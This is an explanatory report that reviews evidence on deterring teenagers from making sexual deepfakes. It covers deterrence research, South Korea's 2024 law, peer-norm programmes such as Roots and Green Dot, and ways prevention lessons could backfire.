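Being caught might teach young people more than descriptions of punishment do. Anwar and Loughran (2011) examined this in *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders*. They repeatedly interviewed young people in Phoenix and Philadelphia whom courts had found guilty of serious offences, asking how likely they thought they were to be caught for various crimes. They compared the answers with the crimes the young people said they had committed and with their arrests.

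In a Bayesian theory, people start with a belief and adjust it as evidence comes in. A simple version for the perceived chance of being caught is

new estimate = (w × old estimate + times caught) / (w + times offended)

Here w is how firmly the person holds the old belief, expressed as a number of cases already seen. Suppose a lesson convinces a boy that one in five pupils who make a fake nude get caught, and he believes this as firmly as if he had seen five cases (w = 5). If he makes one image and is caught, his estimate rises to (1 + 1) / 6, or 33%. If he makes five and is never caught, it falls by half, to (1 + 0) / 10, or 10%.

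Anwar and Loughran found that young people did learn in roughly this way, but slowly. Someone who committed one crime and was arrested raised his estimate of the risk by 6.3% compared with someone who committed one and got away with it. More experienced offenders changed their estimates less, as the theory predicts, because they learned little from one more arrest. The effect also partly carried over between offences, since an arrest for a violent crime raised the perceived risk of being caught for crimes such as theft.

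The study measured beliefs, and Hjalmarsson's research on the switch to adult courts showed that a change in beliefs doesn't necessarily lead to less crime. Its subjects were also far more experienced than a typical 14-year-old who makes a fake nude. A first offender should learn more from being caught, and also from getting away with it, which is an argument for acting quickly on a first incident.

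### Fear appeals

Health campaigns have used fear appeals, messages meant to frighten people into changing their behaviour, for decades. Photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets are one example. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles covering more than 27,000 participants. On average, the messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, and the review found no circumstances in which they backfired.

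Research on fear appeals provides the most favourable evidence for using fear in general. Its findings seem to conflict with the results of the prison visits, but the two bodies of research measured different things. Many studies of fear appeals asked ordinary people about their attitudes or intentions soon after a message, while the prison trials counted later offences among teenagers who were already at risk.

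Other psychologists object that a threat works only when it comes with a clear action that people feel able to take. Without one, people may deal with the fear instead of the danger, by deciding that the message is exaggerated or does not apply to them. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) argued in *Threatening Communication* that the better experiments support this view, because threats changed behaviour only when people felt able to do what the message recommended. Tannenbaum and colleagues agree in part. In their review, threatening messages had about twice the effect when they also told people they could avoid the danger, but they still had some effect when they did not.

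The objection applies less to making sexual deepfakes than to receiving them. A pupil who is thinking about making one can avoid punishment by not doing it, which takes no skill. Avoiding punishment is harder for a pupil who receives one in a group chat. He may fear getting into trouble for having it, worry about what his friends will say if he reports it, and be unsure whether deleting it is enough. A lesson that tells him only that possession is a crime could lead him to keep quiet. If this theory is right, a lesson that also tells him what to do next, and whom he can tell without being punished, should work better.

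Most fear appeals also concern dangers such as cancer, which do not depend on anyone finding out what a person has done. Punishment does depend on that, so a pupil who makes a sexual image of a classmate can reasonably hope to escape punishment by hiding the image.

### South Korea's tougher law

South Korea has come closest to trying deterrence on a national scale. In late August 2024, news spread that people were trading sexual deepfakes of pupils, often sorted by school, in Telegram chat groups. Police began a special crackdown on 28 August. A month later, parliament passed a tougher law, which took effect on 16 October. The maximum sentence for making a sexual deepfake rose from five years to seven, and prosecutors no longer had to prove that the maker meant to distribute it. Possessing, buying or watching one became a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. Schools expanded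 their prevention lessons at about the same time.

The number of teenage suspects in sexual deepfake cases rose from 91 (of 120 suspects) in 2023 to 548 (of 682) in 2024, according to the National Police Agency. Between November 2024 and October 2025, a period almost entirely under the new law, roughly 900 of about 1,450 suspects were teenagers.

The number of cases reported to police shows more clearly when the change happened.

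| Period | Cases reported | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 27 August 2024 | 445 | 1.9 |
| 28 August to 31 December 2024 | 757 | 6.0 |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | about 1,550 | 4.3 |

A simple reading is that the law failed, because reports were more than twice as frequent in its first year as in early 2024. An equally simple reading is that it worked, because they were less frequent than in the last months of 2024. Neither is justified, because the number of recorded cases depends on two things:

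recorded cases = offences × share that victims or others report

If there were 1,000 offences a year and people reported 10% of them, the police would record 100 cases. If the law then cut offences to 700 but the publicity raised reporting to 30%, the police would record 210 cases, even though there were fewer offences.

Reports had already jumped before Parliament voted on the new law, when the scandal was in every newspaper and girls were searching for their own pictures. Many victims probably found out and came forward in those weeks, which is a much more plausible explanation than three times as many teenagers suddenly starting to make images. The number of suspects also depends on the share of cases that police solve, which a crackdown raises. The new law also made suspects of some people who had only watched or kept the images. The later decline in reports could reflect fewer offences,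 or fewer victims coming forward once news coverage faded.

The share of suspects who were teenagers did fall, from 80% in 2024 to about 62% in the following period. This would fit a larger effect on teenagers, who had received the lessons, than on adults. But the number of teenage suspects rose, and their share may have fallen because the police began to catch more adults. The threat of longer prison sentences also could not apply to the 104 teenage suspects in 2024 who were under 14, because they were too young for a criminal conviction in South Korea. A family court could still order other measures for them.

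Korean pupils did not seem to need much teaching about the law. In a November 2024 education ministry survey of 2,145 secondary pupils, about 89% recognised sexual deepfakes as a crime. When asked why people make them, 55% said as a joke. The survey followed months of heavy news coverage, so it does not show what pupils knew beforehand. Finding out whether the law and the lessons reduced the abuse would have required a survey that anonymously asked pupils the same questions before and after the change, especially whether they had been victims.

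There is little research on other countries' laws. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), Rebecca Umbach, Nicola Henry and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries. They found that 2.2% said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes, and 1.8% said they had made, shared or threatened to share them. Both groups included people in countries that already had relevant laws, and the researchers concluded that laws alone are not enough to deter the abuse. That conclusion is reasonable, but a survey at a single point in time cannot show how much abuse there would have been without the laws. Countries where the abuse is already common may also be the first to pass such laws.

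## Experiments that tried to change peer norms

In the largest experiment on peer norms, researchers recruited a few dozen pupils in each school and helped them speak out against conflict, to see whether other pupils would change their behaviour. The experiment involved no lessons or threats of punishment. *Changing Climates of Conflict* (Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow, 2020) describes its design. The researchers ran it in 56 public middle schools in New Jersey in 2012–13, covering 24,191 pupils in grades 5 to 8 (ages 10 to 14), and first published it in 2016. The programme, called Roots, dealt with bullying, harassment and other conflict between pupils, so its results are only indirect evidence about sexual abuse.

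### Recruiting influential pupils

About three weeks into the school year, every pupil received a list of everyone at the school and named up to ten people they had recently chosen to spend time with, in person or online. The researchers wanted to know whose behaviour other pupils saw most, so they asked about time spent together rather than popularity. They called the 10% of pupils named most often "social referents". Many of them had an older sibling or were already dating, according to Princeton University's *Students with influence over peers reduce school bullying by 30 percent* (2016). Some were at the centre of their school's conflicts, and teachers would probably not have chosen them as role models.

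The researchers randomly assigned 28 of the schools to run Roots. In each, an algorithm selected up to 64 pupils, about 15% of the school, balanced by gender and grade. The researchers then invited a random half of them, on average 26 per school, to take part. The number of social referents in that half therefore depended partly on chance.

A trained research assistant met each group every other week, and more than half of the invited pupils attended regularly. The pupils listed the kinds of conflict they saw at their own school, without an adult telling them which problems to address. They wrote slogans about these conflicts and put up posters with their own photographs beside the slogans. They also gave orange wristbands to schoolmates they saw helping someone or calming a dispute, and held a one-day festival with giveaways and a petition.

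### What happened to conflict and to perceived norms

CNN's *The key to stop bullying* (2016) reports the researchers' estimate that Roots cut disciplinary events for conflict from 2,695 to 2,012 among 11,938 pupils, or from about 23 per 100 pupils to 17. The researchers originally described this as a 30% fall, but lowered the figure to 25% in *Correction* (Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow, 2018) because they had divided a difference adjusted for background characteristics by an unadjusted comparison average. *Correction* also notes that the fall was not statistically significant at the 5% level, so the data are compatible with no effect.

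Disciplinary records don't depend on pupils admitting what they did, which is an advantage over the measures used in nearly all trials of bullying programmes. But they include only conflicts that staff noticed and wrote down, and seven of the 56 schools did not supply them. Staff also knew whether their school had the programme, which could have influenced what they reported.

The programme was supposed to work by changing what pupils thought their schoolmates did and approved of. Across whole schools, it made no significant difference to these beliefs. Paluck suggested to CNN that the campaign may have made some pupils think conflict was more widely accepted than they had realised. But compared with other pupils in the Roots schools, those who had contact with the programme's social referents thought more of their schoolmates disapproved of conflict. EGAP's *Brief 05* describes a similar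 result from an earlier experiment by Paluck and Shepherd, in which social referents performed skits and led discussions about harassment. Pupils with more ties to the referents changed their view of the school's norms more.

### Whether it mattered who took part

Conflict fell more in schools whose groups happened to include more social referents. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article *Changing climates of conflict*, it fell by 60% where social referents made up a fifth of the group. In a group of 26, a fifth is about five pupils, so two or three children per school may have made a large difference. A lottery partly decided who was in each group, which makes this comparison stronger than the usual one between programmes that differ in many ways. But it relies on fewer than 30 schools, and one or two unusual schools could change the result.

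*Design-based inference for generalized network experiments with stochastic interventions* (Chattopadhyay, Imai and Zubizarreta, 2023) reanalysed the data by comparing pupils within the Roots schools. It estimated how being invited affected the invited pupils, and how other pupils were affected when their closest eligible friend was invited. The table shows the differences with 95% confidence intervals, in cases per 100 pupils for conflict and in percentage points for the other outcomes.

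| Outcome | Pupil was invited | Closest eligible friend was invited |
|---|---|---|
| Talked about conflict | +7 (2 to 12) | +2 (−4 to 7) |
| Wore a wristband | +14 (10 to 18) | +2 (−2 to 5) |
| Cases of conflict | 0 (−7 to 7) | −1 (−5 to 4) |

Pupils in the programme talked about conflict more and wore more wristbands, but they did not get into fewer conflicts. Inviting a larger share of a school's eligible social referents also tended to raise awareness without reducing conflict. This second result is hard to reconcile with the 60% figure, although the two analyses measured the role of referents differently.

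The reanalysis weakens the idea that better behaviour spread from the chosen pupils to their closest friends, but it does not show that Roots failed. If the programme improved behaviour throughout a school, comparing invited pupils with uninvited ones would miss the improvement, because both groups would have benefited. The interval for invited pupils also includes a fall of six cases per 100, the same size as the estimated effect on whole schools.

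An attempt in Indonesia to repeat the experiment was less successful. *The development and pilot testing of an adolescent bullying intervention in Indonesia* (Bowes, Aryani and colleagues, 2019) describes an adapted version of Roots that also trained teachers to discipline pupils without physical punishment. The researchers randomly assigned eight schools in Central Java, with 5,517 pupils, to run the programme or wait. Over seven months, the share of pupils who said they had been bullied in the past 30 days rose from 68% to 79% in the programme schools and from 63% to 70% in the waiting schools. Perceived norms changed about equally in both groups. The results show no sign of a benefit, though a trial with so few schools could have missed a modest one.

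### Your Voice Your View

Roots left pupils to work out the norm from what others said and did. Another approach is to tell pupils the norm directly, using figures from their own school. Orchowski, Malone and colleagues tested Your Voice Your View, a programme that combines this approach with bystander training, in *Preventing sexual violence among high school students through norms correction and bystander*. They matched 26 high schools in the northeastern United States by size and type, then randomly assigned them to run the programme or wait. In total, 2,685 tenth-grade pupils (ages 15 to 16) answered the first survey.

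The programme had four 50-minute workshops. In the first, pupils used handheld clickers to answer questions about violence anonymously and saw the combined results at once. Later workshops covered consent and ways to step in, and boys and girls met separately for one of them. The boys discussed masculinity and sexual aggression, while the girls learned to recognise danger and resist it. For four weeks, the school also displayed posters with results from its own survey. A 20-minute training session prepared teachers for pupils who refused to believe the figures.

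The programme had no detectable effect on how much sexual aggression pupils reported committing, either two or six months later. At six months, pupils in the programme schools reported about a third as many experiences of unwanted sexual intercourse as pupils in the comparison schools, after allowing for earlier differences (rate ratio 0.33, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.76).

That could be an important benefit, but it does not show that correcting norms works. The girls' workshop taught resistance, which could reduce completed assaults even if no boy changed his mind. The result could also be due to chance. At two later dates, the researchers measured unwanted contact and unwanted intercourse, both committed and suffered by pupils, which makes eight comparisons. The confidence interval implies a p-value of about 0.01. If the programme did nothing, the chance of at least one result that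 strong among eight independent comparisons would be about 8% (1 − 0.99^8).

The schools' privacy rules also prevented Orchowski and colleagues from reliably linking each pupil's answers over time, so they analysed averages for whole schools. The study's hypotheses were about violence committed and suffered, not perceived norms, so it was not set up to show whether the posters failed to change pupils' beliefs or changed them without affecting their behaviour.

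### Green Dot and Coaching Boys into Men

Green Dot, an American bystander programme, has produced some of the most favourable results. *Bystander Program Effectiveness to Reduce Violence Acceptance* (Coker, Bush and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that randomly assigned Kentucky high schools to run the programme or not. Educators gave presentations to whole schools and trained popular pupils to step in when they saw a risk of violence. The researchers surveyed pupils anonymously every spring from 2010 to 2014 and analysed answers from 73,044 of them. Quinones and Navarro list significant falls in acceptance of dating violence and sexual violence.

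Behaviour seems to have improved too. *Bystander Intervention Efficacy to Reduce Teen Dating Violence Among High School Youth* reports that a randomised trial of Green Dot in high schools found significant reductions in perpetration and victimisation. The article also notes that reviews of bystander programmes, many of them for college students, have found mixed effects or none on sexual violence. Green Dot may be better than the typical programme, or its trial may have benefited from its size and length, since a six-month trial would miss a small effect that builds up over several years.

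However, pupils can become less accepting of violence themselves without changing their view of how accepting everyone else is. The lower acceptance of violence in the Green Dot schools is therefore not direct evidence that perceived norms changed.

In Coaching Boys into Men, sports coaches talk to their teams about respect and abuse. Orchowski and colleagues summarise early results from a randomised trial at 16 high schools, where athletes who received the full programme had stronger intentions to step in, recognised abuse better and intervened more often than the comparison group. These results probably overstate the programme's effect, because coaches who deliver all of it may be more committed than those who deliver part of it. Quinones and Navarro report that, a year later, the groups no longer differed significantly in their intentions to step in, but boys in the programme had committed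 less dating abuse and were less likely to laugh at other boys' abuse.

The difference in laughter is perhaps the finding from these trials closest to what the peer-norms account predicts. But the boys reported both outcomes themselves, and the trial cannot show that the lack of laughter caused the fall in abuse. A boy whose coach had persuaded him to treat girls better might well have stopped both the laughing and the abuse.

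### The South African pilot

The Schools Championing Safe South Africa programme tried to correct boys' mistaken beliefs about their peers. *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Preliminary Efficacy of Schools Championing Safe South Africa* (Kuo, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the programme on 282 boys aged 15 to 17. The programme school displayed 12 posters, two at a time, changing them every two weeks. According to one poster, 76% of pupils in grades 10 and 11 would respect someone who tried to stop sexual violence. Boys there also had two one-hour lessons covering consent, empathy, HIV and how to intervene.

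The table shows the share of boys in the programme school who reported sexual violence, which included unwanted touching. The starting figures differ slightly between the two comparisons.

| Reported by boys in the programme school | Before to one month after | Before to six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted sexual violence | 49% to 25% | 47% to 43% |
| Completed sexual violence | 71% to 55% | 72% to 68% |

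Both falls were statistically significant at one month, but neither was at six months. Boys at the comparison school showed no significant change at any point. Almost all the boys (99%) stayed in the study for six months, so dropouts do not explain the fading effect.

The figures fit two explanations equally well. The programme may have worked briefly, with its effect wearing off once the posters came down. Or boys who had just spent weeks reading that their peers condemned sexual violence may have been reluctant to admit to it, and answered more honestly five months later.

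The study also cannot separate the programme's effects from differences between the schools, because Kuo and colleagues randomly assigned only two schools, one to each group. Anything else that happened at one of them, such as a new head teacher or a publicised assault, would look like an effect of the programme. Recruiting more boys at the same two schools would not solve this. Kuo and colleagues describe the study as a pilot and recommend further testing, which seems right.

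### How norm posters work and how researchers evaluate them

The posters were based on a survey of 1,431 pupils at three South African schools. Adrian, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misperceived norms*, asked pupils about their own views and behaviour and those of their peers. They looked for gaps of at least 20 percentage points between the two, a threshold they chose because no standard exists. Pupils underestimated how many of their peers would step in to stop sexual violence or believe a victim, and overestimated how many accepted violence against women and girls.

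Some of these gaps may come from exaggerated answers rather than misperceptions. Pupils who want to look good exaggerate their own disapproval, even in an anonymous survey, but have no reason to exaggerate anyone else's. A boy who thinks his friends are less opposed to violence than they claim could be right, and the poster would then contradict an accurate belief. Adrian and colleagues tried to make their figures more convincing by printing on each poster the share of pupils who said they had answered honestly. The 76% figure also combined boys and girls, so a boy could believe it and still think his own friends were in the other 24%.

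A poster can only use a figure that is both true and reassuring. In the survey, 61% of boys reported committing unwanted touching, kissing or similar acts in the past year, so a poster could not truthfully have said that most boys do not do this. Adrian and colleagues used the lessons instead of posters to cover harmful norms that pupils had judged correctly.

Researchers can evaluate a poster campaign cheaply by surveying students before and after it, or by asking them what they thought of it. *Shifting perspectives* (Livingston, Bellavia and colleagues, 2024) examined high school students' evaluations of a campaign against bullying and sexual harassment that was part of a programme called NAB IT! Students can tell researchers whether they noticed the posters and found them believable, which helps improve a campaign, but their opinions cannot show whether harassment fell.

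A before-and-after survey can be badly misleading without a comparison group. In the first Indonesian pilot of Roots, at four schools in South Sulawesi, the average score for bullying others fell from 4.00 to 2.86 over five months in the programme schools, a drop of 29%. If Bowes and colleagues had studied only those schools, Roots would have looked very successful. But in the comparison schools, which had no programme, the score fell from 4.21 to 2.96, or 30%. Something other than Roots caused most or all of the fall. Pupils may have settled in after the start of the year, or grown tired of a long questionnaire and ticked "never" more often.

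In Central Java, the same kind of before-and-after survey would have made Roots look harmful, because bullying rose in both groups there.

Perceived norms are also hard to measure after a poster campaign, because pupils have already seen the answer on the posters. A pupil who has seen "76%" on a poster every day for two weeks can repeat the figure in a survey without believing it. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking about something the posters did not mention, such as how a pupil's five closest friends would react to a particular incident.

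### Whether changed norms caused the change in behaviour

None of these trials shows that changing perceived norms changed behaviour. In the Roots experiment, conflict appeared to fall across whole schools, but perceived norms did not change schoolwide. They did change among pupils who had contact with social referents, but the original analysis found no sign that this contact reduced conflict, according to Chattopadhyay and colleagues. If norms were the cause, conflict should have fallen most among the pupils whose beliefs changed most.

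Researchers often try to trace such causes with a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a programme into the part that works through a particular belief and the part that does not:

effect through norms = a × b

Here a is the programme's effect on perceived norms, and b is the effect of perceived norms on behaviour. Random assignment to the programme makes the estimate of a trustworthy, but not the estimate of b, because pupils' beliefs about norms were not randomly assigned.

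Suppose a programme raises pupils' estimate of how many classmates disapprove of harassment by 10 percentage points (a = 10), and that among pupils in general, each extra point goes with 0.4 fewer incidents of harassment per 100 pupils (b = −0.4). Multiplying a by b gives an estimate that the change in perceived norms prevented four incidents per 100 pupils. But part of the link between norms and harassment may arise because pupils who harass others choose friends who approve, and then judge the whole class by those friends. If this explains half the link, the true b is −0.2 and the change in perceived norms prevented two incidents per 100 pupils. If it explains the whole link, the change prevented none, but the published estimate would still be four.

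Perceived norms could also improve because behaviour has improved, rather than the reverse. If teachers start watching the corridors and harassment falls, pupils will see less of it and may conclude that their schoolmates disapprove of it. Measuring beliefs some months before behaviour makes this explanation less likely, but pupils whose behaviour is already changing may also be the first to revise their beliefs.

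The programmes also combine norms with other components, such as the resistance training in Your Voice Your View. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reviewed 33 randomised evaluations of programmes that teach social and emotional skills. It concluded that these programmes work best when they combine skills with changes in peer norms and use influential pupils. This is useful to a school choosing a programme, but comparing different programmes cannot isolate the effect of norms.

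One experiment came closer by varying only the norm message. *Differential Effects of Friendship and School Norms on Adolescents’ Defending in Cyberbullying* reports a randomised study in which some pupils received a message that their friends support defending victims, others a message that pupils at their school do, and a control group neither. Pupils who received the message about friends were more willing than the control group to comfort a victim and confront the bully in hypothetical cases. The message about the school had no significant effect, but the two messages did not differ significantly from each other. The results therefore fit the idea that a small group of friends matters more to a teenager than the whole school, but do not establish it.

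This is reasonable evidence that a norm message can change what pupils say they would do, but it doesn't show that they would do it. Defending a victim is also different from refraining from abuse. A stronger test would give some schools posters with figures on what pupils think, and other schools posters of the same design with general advice against abuse. If victims reported less abuse only in the schools with the figures, the information about peers would be the likely cause.

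## How prevention lessons can do harm

A well-meant lesson might leave pupils worse off than no lesson, and some results point in that direction. Scared Straight increased offending, pupils reported more dating violence after the Cleveland lessons, and the only study of cyber sexual abuse in the Emory map had an adverse result. Lessons could do harm in several ways, including by making sexual violence look normal. The norm posters in South Africa used figures chosen to reassure pupils, but carelessly chosen figures could have had that effect.

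| Possible harm | Best evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming figures make the abuse look normal | An experiment on household electricity, and some alcohol campaigns | Shown in related behaviour |
| Lessons advertise the tools | The worries of school staff | Only plausible |
| Warnings to possible victims shift the blame to them | Analyses of sexting campaigns | Blame found in the materials; effect on pupils only plausible |
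| Talk of penalties discourages reporting | Indirect remarks from researchers | Only plausible |
| Lessons for everyone make some pupils feel worse | Trials of mental health lessons | Shown in trials of other lessons, but small |
| Remaining victims suffer more once abuse is rare | Studies of bullying | Shown in related behaviour |

No trial has tested any of these for AI-made sexual images.

### Figures that make abuse look common

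People may start to do more of something when they learn that others do it more than they do. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) showed this with electricity use in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*. They read the meters of 290 homes in San Marcos, California, and hung messages on the front doors. Each message gave the household's recent use, the neighbourhood average and tips for saving energy. On a randomly chosen half of the messages, the researchers also drew a happy face if the household had used less than the average, or a sad face if it had used more.

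The table shows electricity use in kilowatt-hours a day, before the first message and in the week after it.

| Household | Message | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Figures only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Above average | Figures and sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Figures only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Below average | Figures and smiling face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

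The figures alone led heavy users to cut back and light users to use more. These changes almost cancelled out, so homes that got only figures saved an average of 0.05 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with 0.62 in homes that also got a face. The smiling face was a sign to light users that others approved of their low use, and the small rise in their use was not statistically significant.

Every home in the experiment received a message, so part of the rise among light users may have been drift back towards the average. But light users with and without the smiling face should have drifted equally, which makes the comparison between them fairer. In the first week, the difference between their changes could easily have been due to chance (p is about 0.15, calculated from the published test statistics). Over the next three weeks the difference was larger, with a rise of 0.98 without the face and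 0.10 with it (p is about 0.04). This is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that approval removes the unwanted effect.

Schultz and colleagues also cite campaigns against student drinking that increased it, although other such campaigns worked. The result depends on how many people are already below the figure in the message, and nearly everyone is below it when the behaviour is making sexual deepfakes. Suppose that 20 pupils in a school of 1,000 would make an image, and that a lesson stops a quarter of them, which is about the average effect of an anti-cyberbullying programme. If the lesson also made the act seem normal enough that five of the other 980 tried it, they would cancel out the benefit. Those five would be one in 196 of the other pupils, far too few for a teacher to notice.

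Lessons on these subjects often start with numbers. Childnet's *Lesson 3 Responding Step Up Speak Up* (2019), a British lesson plan on online sexual harassment, opens with a five-minute statistics quiz. Under England's new guidance, pupils should learn how common deepfakes are. Steel's figure of 55% would be a particularly bad choice because it is probably wrong and mostly not about abuse. Even an accurate figure can mislead pupils, who may confuse the share of teenagers who know of a victim with the much smaller share who make images.

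If pupils overestimate how common the behaviour is, a teacher could also help by telling them that about 98 in 100 American teenagers report never having made a sexual deepfake of someone else. Because this message presents never making one as typical, it gives pupils who have not made one no reason to start. Based on the experiment, the teacher could add that most of their peers also think it is wrong, if this is true at the school.

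### Lessons that advertise the tools

A pupil who has never heard of nudification tools might learn from a lesson that they exist, that they are easy to use and that other teenagers use them. One British teacher thought her school limited what she could teach because it feared this would happen. Nobody seems to have measured how often lessons have this effect.

Alcohol campaigns are a poor comparison. Students already know where to get a drink, so the campaigns that backfired probably did so by changing what students thought was normal, not by telling them about something new. A lesson that introduced students to a drug or a method of self-harm they had not heard of would be a closer comparison.

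None of the 24 young makers in Thorn's 2024 survey said they had learned of the tools at school, but school was not among the listed answers. The group was also so small that, even if one in 20 makers had learned of the tools at school, there would be about a 29% chance that it included none of them (0.95^24). And few schools taught the subject in 2024, so few pupils could have learned of the tools in a lesson.

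The risk is likely to be highest with younger pupils, who know least about the tools, and it will shrink as the tools become common knowledge. It also depends on what the teacher says. Pupils can discuss consent, harm and how to help a victim without hearing the name of an app or seeing one work. For example, the Common Sense dilemma describes an image that is already circulating, so the teacher doesn't need to name or demonstrate an app.

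### Advice that blames the person pictured

For years, lessons on sexting taught teenagers not to take nude pictures of themselves because somebody might pass them on. The warning is true, but it makes a leak sound like the sender's mistake. *The continuum of symbolic violence* examines three British campaigns, "Exposed", "Sexting" and "Just send it", and concludes that they blame victims and dismiss the responsibility of the people who share the pictures. An article on the website Transforming Society similarly criticises such campaigns for treating abuse as the victim's failure to assess a risk.

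These analyses cover only what the campaigns contain, so they cannot show whether pupils who saw the campaigns blamed victims more afterwards, or whether any of them shared more pictures. Many people who have never had such a lesson also blame victims.

Some evidence links such blame to abuse. MediaSmarts, a Canadian media literacy organisation, asked young people how much they agreed with various excuses, including that a girl "shouldn't be surprised if her sexts get shared after a breakup". Among the third who agreed most, 53% had shared a sext, compared with 17% of the middle third and 11% of the lowest. The difference is large, but young people who have shared someone's picture have a reason to adopt the excuse afterwards. If blame explains only part of the difference, a lesson that slightly increased blame would increase sharing by much less than these figures suggest.

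AI makes the old advice against sending nudes useless as well as unfair, because a sexual image can now be made from an ordinary photograph. Telling pupils instead to keep their accounts private, or not to post pictures of their faces, would do little to stop a classmate, who probably follows the account already and can take a photograph at school. It would also let classmates blame the victim for posting pictures, as some adults Flynn and colleagues interviewed did.

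Lessons can oppose victim-blaming directly. In the Childnet plan, pupils spend 20 minutes on a comic strip about victim-blaming and another 15 minutes writing statements of support. Pupils in the small pilot of Send Me a Pic? also blamed victims less after the lessons. The danger therefore comes from a particular kind of warning, which a school can leave out.

### Warnings that discourage reporting

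The more serious lessons make the punishment sound, the harder it may be for pupils to tell an adult about a fake nude. A pupil who sees one on a friend's phone may want the friend to stop but not to go to prison. Victims can also struggle to decide whether to tell, since the maker may be a friend, a former boyfriend or somebody popular enough to make their lives miserable.

If witnesses react this way, stressing penalties could weaken deterrence. Suppose pupils put the chance of getting caught at 20% and rate the consequences at 100 units, so the expected penalty is 20. A lesson on criminal law raises that rating to 150. But it also makes witnesses more reluctant to report, and once pupils notice this, they lower their estimate of the chance of getting caught to 12%. The expected penalty is then 0.12 × 150 = 18, less than before the lesson. In this example, the lesson weakens deterrence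 if the perceived chance of getting caught falls by more than a third.

Witnesses may also fear getting into trouble. A girl who has learned that possessing these images is a crime may wonder whether she would break the law by taking a screenshot to show her teacher. England's guidance reassures pupils who seek help about an image of themselves, but a friend with a copy on her phone may need the same reassurance.

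This is plausible, but evidence that talk of penalties reduces reporting is lacking. The closest research is about victim-blaming. The Evening Times article *Calls for more guidance for schools on handling sexual image sharing* describes work in seven English schools and colleges by Lloyd, a research fellow at the University of Bedfordshire, who used focus groups, observations and case reviews. Lloyd says that because of victim-blaming, pupils "may not disclose what has happened to a teacher". This suggests that embarrassment and a lack of support from other pupils could keep victims silent even in a school that never mentions the police.

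Threats of punishment could also encourage some victims to report, by convincing them that adults take the matter seriously. To find out whether threats encourage more reports than they discourage, a researcher could randomly assign classes to the same lesson with or without the section on penalties, then ask pupils whether they would report a close friend. Judging by Thorn's figures on telling parents, more pupils would say yes than would actually report, but the difference between the classes would still be informative.

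### Lessons that make some pupils feel worse

The best trial of whether lessons given to all pupils can do harm tested mindfulness, the practice of paying calm attention to one's thoughts and feelings. Earlier, smaller studies had looked promising. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Kuyken, Ball and colleagues, 2022) reports the main results of the MYRIAD trial, which covered 8,376 pupils aged 11 to 14 at 84 British schools. Schools chosen at random taught ten mindfulness lessons, while the others continued their usual social and emotional teaching.

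A year later, the lessons had made little or no difference to pupils' risk of depression, behavioural difficulties or well-being. All three differences were 0.02 standard deviations or less, and the confidence intervals excluded differences larger than 0.07. Poor teaching is an unlikely explanation, because pupils attended nine of the ten lessons on average and teachers covered 83% of the material.

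The mindfulness group did slightly worse on five of 28 other outcomes. For instance, those pupils reported more hyperactivity both straight after the lessons and a year later, though the difference was only about 0.08 standard deviations. The trial tested 31 outcomes at two points in time, so one or two harmful results would be expected by chance if the lessons had no effect. It found six, counting hyperactivity twice, and no significant benefits. Because the outcomes overlap, this suggests harm but doesn't prove it.

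Pupils who were already struggling seem to have fared worst. *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence* (Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues, 2022) found that among pupils at high risk of mental health problems, those who took the mindfulness lessons scored 1.4 points higher on a depression scale straight afterwards than those who did not (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 2.53). That is about an eighth of a standard deviation, too small a difference to matter clinically. The analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests.

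The harm does not seem to have lasted. Jones, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Longer term impact of universal school-based mindfulness training* that the small negative effects had disappeared by the two-year follow-up. In the larger of two groups of schools, pupils who had taken the lessons reported slightly better well-being, although the pandemic had reduced the response rate to 42%.

WISE Teens had more worrying results but a weaker design. Its eight sessions taught skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, which helps people handle strong emotions. The study compared 563 pupils who took the programme with 508 who had ordinary lessons, but did not assign them at random. According to PsyPost's *Study highlights potential adverse effects of universal school based mental health programs*, depression worsened significantly in 13% of the programme group and 7% of the comparison group.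 If the programme caused the whole difference, it harmed about one pupil in 17. Most differences had gone six months later, but programme pupils still reported poorer relationships with their parents. Prevention Services Clearinghouse's *WISE Teens*, a US government review, gives the study its lowest rating, so the result should count for much less than MYRIAD's.

It is unclear why such lessons would upset anyone. They may lead pupils to dwell on bad feelings without enough help to manage them, but Jones and colleagues consider the evidence for this weak. Mindfulness replaced other social and emotional teaching in about a quarter of the MYRIAD classes, so some pupils may have missed more helpful lessons.

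A lesson on sexual deepfakes may be painful for a pupil who has been depicted in one. If 4% of teenagers have been depicted, as in Thorn's 2025 survey, a class of 30 contains about one victim on average, and the teacher will usually not know who it is. The person who made the image could be in the same room. Other girls may leave worried that such images of them exist, with no way to check.

### Victims who remain when abuse becomes rare

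A programme can help most pupils and still leave a few worse off. In the University of Groningen's *Why is an effective anti-bullying programme not good news for all pupils?*, KiVa researcher René Veenstra reports that the share of pupils being bullied in Dutch schools fell from 20% to 3.5% after the KiVa programme began, leaving about one victim per class. These chronic victims were worse off than those in comparison schools, which researchers call the healthy context paradox.

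When bullying falls, the remaining victims have fewer classmates who share the experience. A pupil who suffers alone may conclude that something is wrong with her, whereas one of many victims can blame the bullies or the school. She may also lose friends. *When healthy classrooms hurt* (Hoffmann, Basa and Kollár, 2026) examined 915 Hungarian pupils in 40 classes. Victims had fewer friends and more classmates who disliked them, and both patterns were stronger in classes with less bullying. The study collected data at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether bullying made these pupils lose friends or bullies picked pupils who had few.

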